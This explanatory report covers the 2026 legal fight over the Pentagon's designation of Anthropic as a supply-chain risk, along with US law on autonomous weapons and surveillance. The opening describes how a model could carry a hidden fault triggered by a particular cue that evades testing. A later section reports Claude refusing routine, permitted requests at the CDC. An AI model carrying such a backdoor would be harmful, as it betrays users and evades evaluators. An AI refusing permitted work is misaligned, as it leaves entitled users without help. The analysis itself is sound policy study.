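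Rare or concealed behaviour is harder to find. If a fault appears at random in one task out of 1,000, a test with 3,000 prompts has about a 95 percent chance of triggering it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). But this calculation doesn't apply to a fault that depends on a particular cue. A model could behave normally until it encounters a certain place name or date, and a million prompts without that cue would not trigger the fault. Examining the weights may not help much either, because nobody can reliably predict everything a model will do from billions of numbers. Passing the tests is good evidence about the kinds of work the evaluators tried, but weaker evidence about other kinds.

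Sabotage would be difficult too. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have to guess which cue would appear in an operation it wanted to stop. A narrow cue might never appear, while a broad one, such as any request to plan an air strike, would probably appear in the tests. The company would also have to keep the plan secret from its own staff.

Anthropic pointed out in court that other developers could do the same. The government answered that it had particular reasons to distrust Anthropic. In September, the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such manipulation (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), whereas Lin had found no basis for suspecting it.

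Wei and Shu suggest protections that don't require trust in a supplier's motives. They want the military to decide when to change versions, be able to return to an old one, and design its systems so that it can replace one company's model with another's. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test the design. But the Pentagon already has part of it with Claude Gov, since no new version goes into use without the Pentagon's approval. The Pentagon has to use an older model while it checks the new one, which conflicts with Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release.

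### The refusals at the CDC

A developer can also obstruct a government customer unintentionally. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The court record doesn't describe the requests, but a likely explanation is that questions about dangerous germs that are routine at the CDC would be suspicious from an anonymous member of the public.

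Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with Anthropic's solution.

At the July hearing, Harlow cited the incident as an example of what the Pentagon feared, because a guardrail had blocked a permitted use. Lin pointed out that the CDC had been using the commercial model. Her objection is a good one for Claude Gov, which Anthropic built to refuse less. Some worry remains, because a model trained on broad principles may apply them in ways its developer did not expect. Katsas gave weight to the fact that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users' tasks "on more than one occasion".

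The refusals are poor evidence of sabotage, since the CDC's staff could see them and Anthropic helped fix them. But a soldier might not have time to wait for a fix, so the Pentagon has good reason to test a model on urgent tasks and keep a backup ready.

### Why stronger enforcement looks like a greater risk

A developer that can stop a forbidden use also has the technical means to stop a permitted one. A classifier that blocks mass surveillance could block a lawful intelligence search after an update or by mistake. The 2018 supply-chain law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to "deny" or "disrupt" its operation, so evidence that a developer's safeguards work can also be evidence that the developer could manipulate its product in this way.

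In court, Anthropic's best defence against the charge of sabotage was that it could not see or control what the military did with Claude. That is also the best reason to doubt that its red lines would hold. Anthropic had offered a contract sentence disclaiming "any right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and Google reportedly accepted nearly the same words in April. The Pentagon evidently found that sentence acceptable, so the obstacle to a deal was the two restrictions Anthropic wanted to keep alongside it.

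By its own account, OpenAI has much more technical power over its deployed models than Anthropic has over Claude Gov. It can update its classifiers while the military is using the system, which is close to what Michael feared Anthropic might do. The Pentagon still reached its deal with OpenAI on the day Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so technical power alone can't explain why the Pentagon treated the two companies differently.

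A defender of the Pentagon could reply that such power is tolerable in a supplier that has agreed to all lawful uses, since Thayer objects specifically to one that "reserves control over lawful military uses". This position is coherent, but it gives OpenAI a reason to hesitate before blocking anything the Pentagon considers lawful. If OpenAI blocked such a use during an operation, officials could accuse it of the same thing they accused Anthropic of, with better evidence that the company was able to interfere.

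The two sides could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance on what the classifiers block. The Pentagon could approve each update and have an override for emergencies. Commanders would then have less to fear from the developer, but the developer would have to trust the Pentagon not to use the override outside emergencies.

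## Does the law already forbid the disputed uses, and who should decide?

US law limits parts of both uses that Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out, but it doesn't completely forbid either. Pentagon officials have often answered concerns about AI by pointing to the rules they already follow. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that one official said in June 2026 that the military obeys US law and its own policies, and that these keep a person "in the loop" for critical operational decisions. If existing rules guaranteed that human role and also prevented mass surveillance, a developer's use restrictions would be redundant.

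### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The official was relying on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

"Appropriate" can be read broadly. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an explanation by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. She wrote that the rule requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but not to control it by hand, so the weapon can operate on its own once deployed.

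Suppose a commander sends 20 drones over a ten-kilometre square for an hour to destroy air-defence radars. The commander has chosen the place, time and kind of target, but the drones' software decides which objects are radars and attacks them. This could well satisfy the directive, but it would breach Anthropic's restriction if Claude were choosing the targets.

The official also told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually describes a weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected, which the directive calls semi-autonomous. But the directive also covers fully autonomous weapons, whose individual targets nobody selects. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 version, described the directive more accurately when he told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system"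 (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive's main safeguard is a review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before the military uses it in operations. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an "urgent military need". The review is a real check on badly designed weapons, but everyone who conducts it works inside the Pentagon, and the defense secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

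The law of armed conflict supports the Pentagon's claim better. It prohibits attacks that fail to distinguish fighters from civilians or are likely to cause excessive civilian harm. If Claude is as unreliable in a weapon as Amodei believes, some of the uses he wanted to exclude are already illegal. But these rules apply to each weapon according to the circumstances of its use. A weapon that relied on Claude might be unlawful in a city and lawful against warships on the open sea, and the Pentagon would make that judgment from its own tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban. They would hardly need one if existing law already prohibited these weapons.

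The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may also miss the software that frontier models are most likely to run. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. For example, if a model in a data centre picks out a truck for a distant drone to attack, the drone is plainly a weapon, but it is less clear whether the model counts as one.

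### Has the Pentagon changed the directive?

On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Trump wanted the update to reflect AI's changing capabilities and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". He did not specify whether to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

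The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for revising the existing definitions instead of replacing them. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the September deadline. Congress's defence committees should know, because the Pentagon must brief them within 30 days of any change.

The Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. In the autumn Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If a developer's contract requires human control only where existing rules do, as OpenAI's does, the new directive's wording could matter more than the contract's.

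### What surveillance law covers

Under the Fourth Amendment, the police usually need a warrant to search a home or a phone. But in the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for many records they share with a business, such as a bank or a phone company. The court limited that principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that the police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location history from a phone company.

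*Carpenter* concerned records that the government had demanded. Intelligence agencies take a narrow view of constitutional protection for data people have shared with companies, according to two civil liberties groups' brief supporting Anthropic, attached to the ACLU's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). On that view, an agency that buys location records needs no warrant.

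The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 covers wiretapping and certain other kinds of collection for intelligence purposes. The government usually needs an order from a special court to target someone inside the United States. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 so that agencies could collect messages from US companies without a separate order for each target, as long as the targets were foreigners abroad. If an American writes to one of these targets, agencies may collect those messages too. The act regulates only particular collection techniques, so it does not cover buying data from a broker.

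Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs intelligence work more generally, including much of the collection done abroad. Agencies must handle Americans' information under procedures approved by the attorney general, but they don't need a court's permission for the collection itself. A president can also change the order without Congress. Americans' data often passes through or is stored in other countries, so foreign collection picks up a good deal of it. The ACLU brief cites 2013 news reports that the National Security Agency was collecting nearly 5 billion phone location records a day, some of them Americans'.

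### Data from brokers

Phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers buy the records, combine them with other data and sell the result. In a January 2021 memo, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from US smartphones from brokers for two and a half years. It kept the records in a separate database, which staff could search with approval from the agency's own officials.

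Special Operations Command bought Locate X, which lets users draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and trace where else one of those phones has been. Military customers also obtained data from X-Mode, whose code was in a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. Several parts of the Pentagon have bought internet traffic records that can show which websites a person visits.

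The government can arrest people or put them on a watchlist, so its purchases of this data raise a problem that an advertiser's don't. That problem remains even though, as defenders of the purchases can point out, advertisers and foreign governments can buy much the same data, so a ban would handicap only US agencies. A panel advising the director of national intelligence recognised the problem in 2022, writing that the government "would never have been permitted to compel" billions of people to carry tracking devices, and that smartphones and other commercial technology had had the same effect.

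### A protest, step by step

Suppose 10,000 people attend a lawful protest, and an agency wants to know who they are. It has bought a month of phone location records for the city. The records don't include names, but they show where each phone is overnight. The table shows how current law applies to each step.

| Step | Does a law forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Buy the location records | No federal statute does. How the Fourth Amendment applies to purchases is disputed. |
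| List every phone near the protest | No statute does. The same constitutional dispute applies. |
| Follow each phone home and match it to a name | No statute forbids the matching itself. The Privacy Act may apply once the list identifies people. |
| Add each person's public posts | Reading them is legal. The Privacy Act limits which records the agency may collect and keep. |
| Ask a model for a profile of every person | The Privacy Act forbids profiles that record protest activity, with broad exceptions. |

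The main obstacle is the Privacy Act of 1974, which bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, including the right to protest. But an agency may keep such records if a statute or the person concerned authorises them, or if they are relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. If someone at the protest threw a bottle at a police officer, an agency could argue that the whole crowd was relevant to its investigation. A court might well reject that argument, but people who don't know that an agency has a file on them can't easily challenge it.

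Pentagon officials are therefore right that the law restricts the last step, at least when the agency's only purpose is to monitor a protest. But the law does not prevent mass surveillance, because an agency can complete most of the steps without a judge's approval, and a different stated purpose may make the last one lawful.

The example also quantifies Amodei's point about analysts' time. At two hours per profile, one analyst would need 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work, to build 10,000 profiles, but with a model the work might take an afternoon.

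Until June 2026, a more direct rule prohibited agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. The rule was in guidance that accompanied President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum, and Trump's memorandum rescinded both. The new policy prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which adds little, because it applies only where an agency lacks authority or another rule already forbids the activity. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, describes the new commitments to civil liberties as "lip service".

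### Who should set the limits?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that the president and the officials who answer to him should decide, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. He also objects to letting "profit-seeking corporations" define the terms of war. Even people who share Anthropic's views have reason to worry, because if one company can veto surveillance that it considers wrong, another can veto the defence of an ally that its chief executive dislikes.

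Trump's June memorandum turns this view into policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which the military depends. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including when those companies are only subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less clear than that, since a written restriction did not give Anthropic the ability to disable Claude Gov. The memorandum's wording about disabling or degrading a system better fits OpenAI's classifiers, which OpenAI says it can update.

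Accountability also depends on people finding out what the government does, because voters can't punish a president for a programme they have never heard of. In their joint brief, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology point out that agencies collect Americans' data in bulk outside any statutory framework or court oversight. A supplier's refusal also isn't much of a veto if the government can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

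Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems and then reserving control over lawful operations. That objection was stronger in February 2026, when the Pentagon had few alternatives to Claude, than it is now.

Developers have two arguments of their own, and Amodei has used both. The first is that they know how their models fail. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to listen to Anthropic about weapons, but it doesn't obviously entitle Anthropic to make the final decision. The company could hand over its test results and let the Pentagon judge the risk, as an aircraft manufacturer does when it tells an air force how fast a plane can safely fly. Expertise is also little help with surveillance, because someone can know how Claude behaves without knowing how much privacy Americans should have.

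On surveillance, Amodei has to rely on a company's freedom to decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, even if the law allows it. Thayer replies that a company that declines can't also expect the benefits of being a military supplier. That is too strong as a general rule, since suppliers often sell on limited terms, which the buyer can refuse. The more serious weakness in Amodei's position is that a company's restriction binds only that company, and only while its managers want to keep it. OpenAI and Google dropped bans on military uses, and they now do work that Anthropic would not accept on the Pentagon's terms.

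A statute would solve that problem. It would bind the Pentagon whichever model the department used, and no developer would lose a sale to a less scrupulous rival by insisting on the same limit. Allison McManus's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the Center for American Progress in October 2026, urges Congress to act. Basumallik and colleagues at the think tank LawAI suggest that Congress consider writing all or part of Directive 3000.09 into law.

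They also recognise the best objection, that a statute can be too rigid or quickly become obsolete. They would let the Pentagon waive some requirements and have the law expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to reconsider it. Congress has been slow so far. Last year's defence act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems, and developers will have released many new models by then. The act also counts a system as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, which could exclude a powerful model used by a small targeting team.

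On autonomous weapons, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to provide information. Besides the briefings on changes to the directive, the Pentagon must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Last year's act also requires it to notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive, with its reasons and the waiver's expected length. It doesn't have to tell them if the waiver lasts longer than expected. Congress can use this information to decide whether to intervene, but the reporting requirements don't stop the Pentagon from doing anything.

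Congress has the best claim to decide on surveillance, because the question is about citizens' rights and the answer shouldn't change with each new model. Weapons are harder, because a rule about what today's models can safely do may soon be out of date. Congress could still require testing and a way to stop the weapon, and leave the technical standards to people who know the systems, including their developers. Until Congress acts, a developer's refusal is one of the few limits that the executive branch can't change alone.

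### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced several bills on military AI around the start of June. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each had a proposal, and Senator Mark Kelly wrote one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June 2 bill would ban using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. On June 8, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, who hold senior positions on military spending and policy, introduced the most influential bill.

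The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the Coons-Reed text in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also drew substantially on the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force.

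The committee's text is weaker on domestic surveillance, from which it protects Americans in less specific terms than the other Democratic senators' bills do. Congress came closer to restricting purchases from data brokers in 2024, when the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

The main provisions in the Senate draft concern how the military uses AI, and would not directly protect a supplier from retaliation over its terms. Basumallik and colleagues address that problem more closely by urging Congress to ensure that the Pentagon applies its assessment standards "uniformly and transparently, not reactively" to developers. That would make it harder for the Pentagon to invent a standard for one company after a dispute, but would not stop it from designating the company a supply-chain risk.

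### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate committee finished its version on June 10. It would put the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out some of what that means. An autonomous weapon would need:

- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to do it
- a way for them to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
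- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of failures and near misses. The only flat ban is on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

Even this version would permit much of what Anthropic refused to support. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A drone could still choose and attack a target by itself if an operator could watch and stop it. The draft would give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. It also doesn't mention the directive's existing waivers, so the Pentagon might argue that it could still skip the review.

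The House took a looser approach. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May, would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy. The policy would have to cover testing, ways for operators to override a system, and audit records, but the Pentagon would decide how strict to make each of them. Basumallik and colleagues note that the House version would also require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

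The House text is broader than the directive in one respect, because it covers AI that recommends targets or otherwise materially influences decisions about force, even when the AI is not part of a weapon. That would include the targeting software that concerns CSIS, and probably many military uses of frontier models. Another section would set up a system for putting new models on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms, with the objective of doing so within 30 days of public release, the same target as in Hegseth's January memorandum. The system would still have to meet existing testing requirements.

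The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By October 15 the full House had passed a version, but the Senate still had only its committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

A newer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers, and includes the year's intelligence authorisation act. Its early sections include autonomy requirements for uncrewed boats and standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. The Senate and House rules on human judgment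 could have changed considerably in the negotiations, and the new text was still a bill on December 8.

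## May a government penalise a developer for refusing?

The Pentagon may stop buying from a developer whose terms it dislikes. Both courts that heard Anthropic's lawsuits accepted this, and Anthropic itself offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Judge Lin cited *Perkins v. Lukens Steel*, a 1940 Supreme Court case, on the government's broad freedom to choose its contractors. The Pentagon could therefore have ended its work with Anthropic and bought from OpenAI instead.

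The US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasts this with winding down the relationship "through ordinary procurement channels". Besides ending a contract, a designation stops other companies from using the supplier's product in their work for the Pentagon and publicly marks the supplier as a danger. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that most of the government's measures were illegal punishment. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 supply-chain law.

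Anthropic had to sue twice, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains. Only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under the 2018 law, but as an appeals court it generally can't be the first court to hear Anthropic's other claims. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

### The two statutes

Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The statute covers the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise subvert it. In 2012 the Pentagon described such adversaries as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

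The 2018 supply-chain law has a list similar to Section 3252's, but it refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and to manipulating a product instead of subverting a system. Much of the appeals court case depended on these differences.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise manipulate a product |
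| Technology covered | Items for national security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Who can exclude a supplier | The defence secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless the need is urgent |
| Milder measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available and explain this to Congress | The agency head must find that none is reasonably available |
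| Reviewing court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |

A supplier has 60 days after receiving notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

Both statutes plainly cover the danger that a network equipment company secretly controlled by a foreign spy agency will hide a listening device in a router. Suppose instead that an American company openly sells software that won't perform certain tasks. It is hard to call that company an adversary, so Section 3252 probably doesn't apply. The 2018 law might, depending on whether "manipulate" includes limits that a supplier sets openly.

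### Opposite results in the spring

In the first decision, on March 26, Lin temporarily blocked all the measures except the designation under the 2018 law. On April 8, a D.C. Circuit panel of Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend that designation.

The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm to the government of having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict" (MeriTalk). The order left the designation in place only until the court had fully reviewed it, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

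The appeals court called the harm "contained", although Anthropic had warned of losses in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But Lin had already blocked the broadest measures, so the court was weighing the effect of one designation, not the whole campaign. It also agreed to hear the case quickly, with oral argument on May 19.

The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic and one, by Joel Thayer, for the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The briefs show how widely the designation alarmed people, but their number has no legal weight.

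### Judge Lin on speech

In her final ruling of August 27, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

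Government lawyers argued that the case involved a contract negotiation, not protected speech. Lin answered that a negotiation can raise matters of great public concern, and that Anthropic had publicly discussed how far the government should use frontier AI. She relied partly on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court let the gun-rights group proceed with its claim that a New York official had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views.

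Civil liberties groups made a similar comparison. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites *Backpage.com v. Dart*, in which an appeals court stopped a sheriff from pressing credit card companies to cut off a website. Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic also pressured third parties.

The government did not dispute that its actions would deter speech. Lin quoted trade associations that described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers had contacted the company with worries about the measures.

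The two sides disagreed most about what caused the measures. Lin pointed to the posts of February 27, in which Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric, and to Michael's complaint about the company's hostility in the press. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the negotiations had become public. The government replied that Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years without punishment, and that the measures came only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

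Lin answered that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the same restrictions for two years and had given it a high security clearance, so the restrictions alone had not made it distrust the company. Lin also noted that the government's lawyers now said Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have spared Anthropic the measures.

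Her first answer is stronger than her second. On February 24, Hegseth had told Anthropic it could avoid the designation by accepting "all lawful uses". His own ultimatum is better evidence of what he would have done than what government lawyers argued months later. If Anthropic had signed, he would probably have dropped the threat.

But the refusal doesn't explain why the government went so far. A customer that can't agree on terms has no need to tell mortgage regulators to stop using the product, or to forbid its other suppliers from dealing with the company. The government had to show that it would have taken these measures even without the public criticism, and Lin found no evidence that national security required measures this broad.

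Lin also considered the Supreme Court's test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which gives the government more freedom to respond to the speech of its employees. Later cases extended the test to contractors. She held that it did not apply, because the government had gone beyond deciding whom to hire and had used its power over companies generally. She added that the government would lose under that test too. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not say yes or no.

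### Judge Lin on notice

Lin also found a violation of the Fifth Amendment's due process clause. A damaged reputation isn't enough for such a claim, but a company can bring one if an official label also takes away a legal right. Anthropic had lost the right to compete for government work. Lin relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had listed Hesai as a "Chinese military company", and the appeals court held that the listing triggered due process protection.

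The government normally has to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away such a right, unless it has an urgent reason to act first. Lin saw no urgent reason. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it could have kept the existing version while it heard Anthropic's side. Its plan to keep using Claude for up to six months also weakens its claim of urgency. Anthropic raised this contradiction in the other case.

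Michael had based his risk assessment largely on the belief that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. With advance notice, the company could have corrected him in a day, but it learned the basis for the designation only after it sued.

### Judge Lin on Section 3252

The designation would have failed under the statute even without the constitutional violations. Lin read Section 3252 as covering covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the government offered no evidence that the company would secretly sabotage a model. She wrote that an IT vendor "does not become a potential adversary" whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

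The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations required. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were not available, but the record contained no discussion of any, such as ending the contract, refusing new versions or keeping Claude out of particular systems. His six identical notices to congressional committees omitted the explanation that the statute requires. Under the regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did so while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but nobody had changed the regulation. He was also unlikely to be impartial in the middle of a dispute with the supplier.

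The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Its lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the ban and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant it literally. Lin refused, because Hegseth had never withdrawn the order. She noted that the Pentagon could also enforce it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

### The claim Anthropic lost

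Anthropic had also argued that Trump had no power to tell every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled for the government on this claim, holding that the company had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the constitutional authority to issue the directive. Anthropic had cited several procurement statutes only in passing, and under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a claim that a president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim.

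This loss could matter in a later dispute. Lin blocked agencies from carrying out the order because of its retaliatory motive and the lack of notice. A president who gave a supplier a hearing, avoided insults and cited a plausible security reason would have a much better chance of defending a similar order.

Lin set aside Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation and granted a permanent injunction. She refused a seven-day delay because the government had already been under her temporary order for five months.

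Five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, defeated a claim about unauthorised sanctions because they had taken only interim steps, but they still lost on the speech and due process claims.

### The appeals court's ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion's main passages.

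Katsas started from the statute's definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. He held that this requires no bad motive. The court accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic had answered the Pentagon's fears by explaining that it can't reach a model once the military has it. Katsas replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The Pentagon could avoid that risk by keeping an old version, but it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", he wrote.

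The difference between the two statutes supports part of this reading. In 2018 Congress could have copied the existing definition, which required an adversary, but it chose broader words. A supplier can also endanger an operation without wanting to harm the country. For example, a navigation company that sincerely opposed a war could endanger soldiers who relied on its maps by programming them to fail near the border.

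Katsas's reasoning has a gap, though. The law covers manipulating a product, but the two red lines were contract terms that nothing in the model enforced. The majority had to infer that a company willing to insist on such terms might later train them into Claude. The Pentagon's worry had some basis, since Claude had refused some government users' requests before, but those refusals came from safeguards that Anthropic had designed for the public.

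At the argument in May, the judges had also asked about AI's unpredictability. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability can't justify singling out Anthropic, because the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Its case therefore depended on trust in the company.

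The majority was also less demanding than Lin about milder measures. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. That is a reasonable objection to having the Pentagon study each use separately, but a weaker one to simpler alternatives, such as refusing new versions of Claude while moving to another supplier.

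### Notice and motive in the appeals court

The 2018 law normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the agency decides. The Pentagon skipped this step by claiming urgency. It sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. The majority held that any mistake in skipping the step was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

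This reasoning works if the later hearing could have changed the decision. But Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was "final", and by June the Pentagon had spent three months removing Claude and defending the designation in court. An official is more likely to change course before a public commitment than after it. If a denied request for reconsideration always makes an earlier failure to give notice harmless, an agency can skip the notice and cure the error later by denying reconsideration.

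The majority also rejected the due process claim, holding that the need to move quickly let the Pentagon hear Anthropic afterwards.

The court agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not from that advocacy. Reason used this finding as its headline, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Dorf on Law had questioned the retaliation claim in March.

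Refusing to sell on certain terms is a business decision, which the Constitution usually protects much less than an opinion. If the government could never respond to a refusal that the supplier had also explained in a newspaper, any contractor could protect itself by giving interviews. But a rule that always allowed a response would let an official punish a critic and cite a disagreement over terms as the reason.

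### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words listed with it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that Congress meant intentional, deceptive acts of the same kind. Courts often interpret lists this way. If a sign forbids "knives, guns and other weapons", a guard shouldn't confiscate an umbrella, even though someone could use one as a weapon.

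On her reading, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow, so the Pentagon could plan for those limits or buy from another supplier.

She also reasoned that the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The government could then use a law about sabotage to win a negotiation.

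Her warning is convincing because many products contain deliberate limits. Some drones won't fly near an airport, and a software licence may allow only 500 users. Under the majority's definition, each limit could count as manipulating a product to deny a function. The majority could answer that the Pentagon must also find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work. Those conditions would protect most suppliers if courts examined the findings closely, but the majority accepted Hegseth's findings without requiring much detail.

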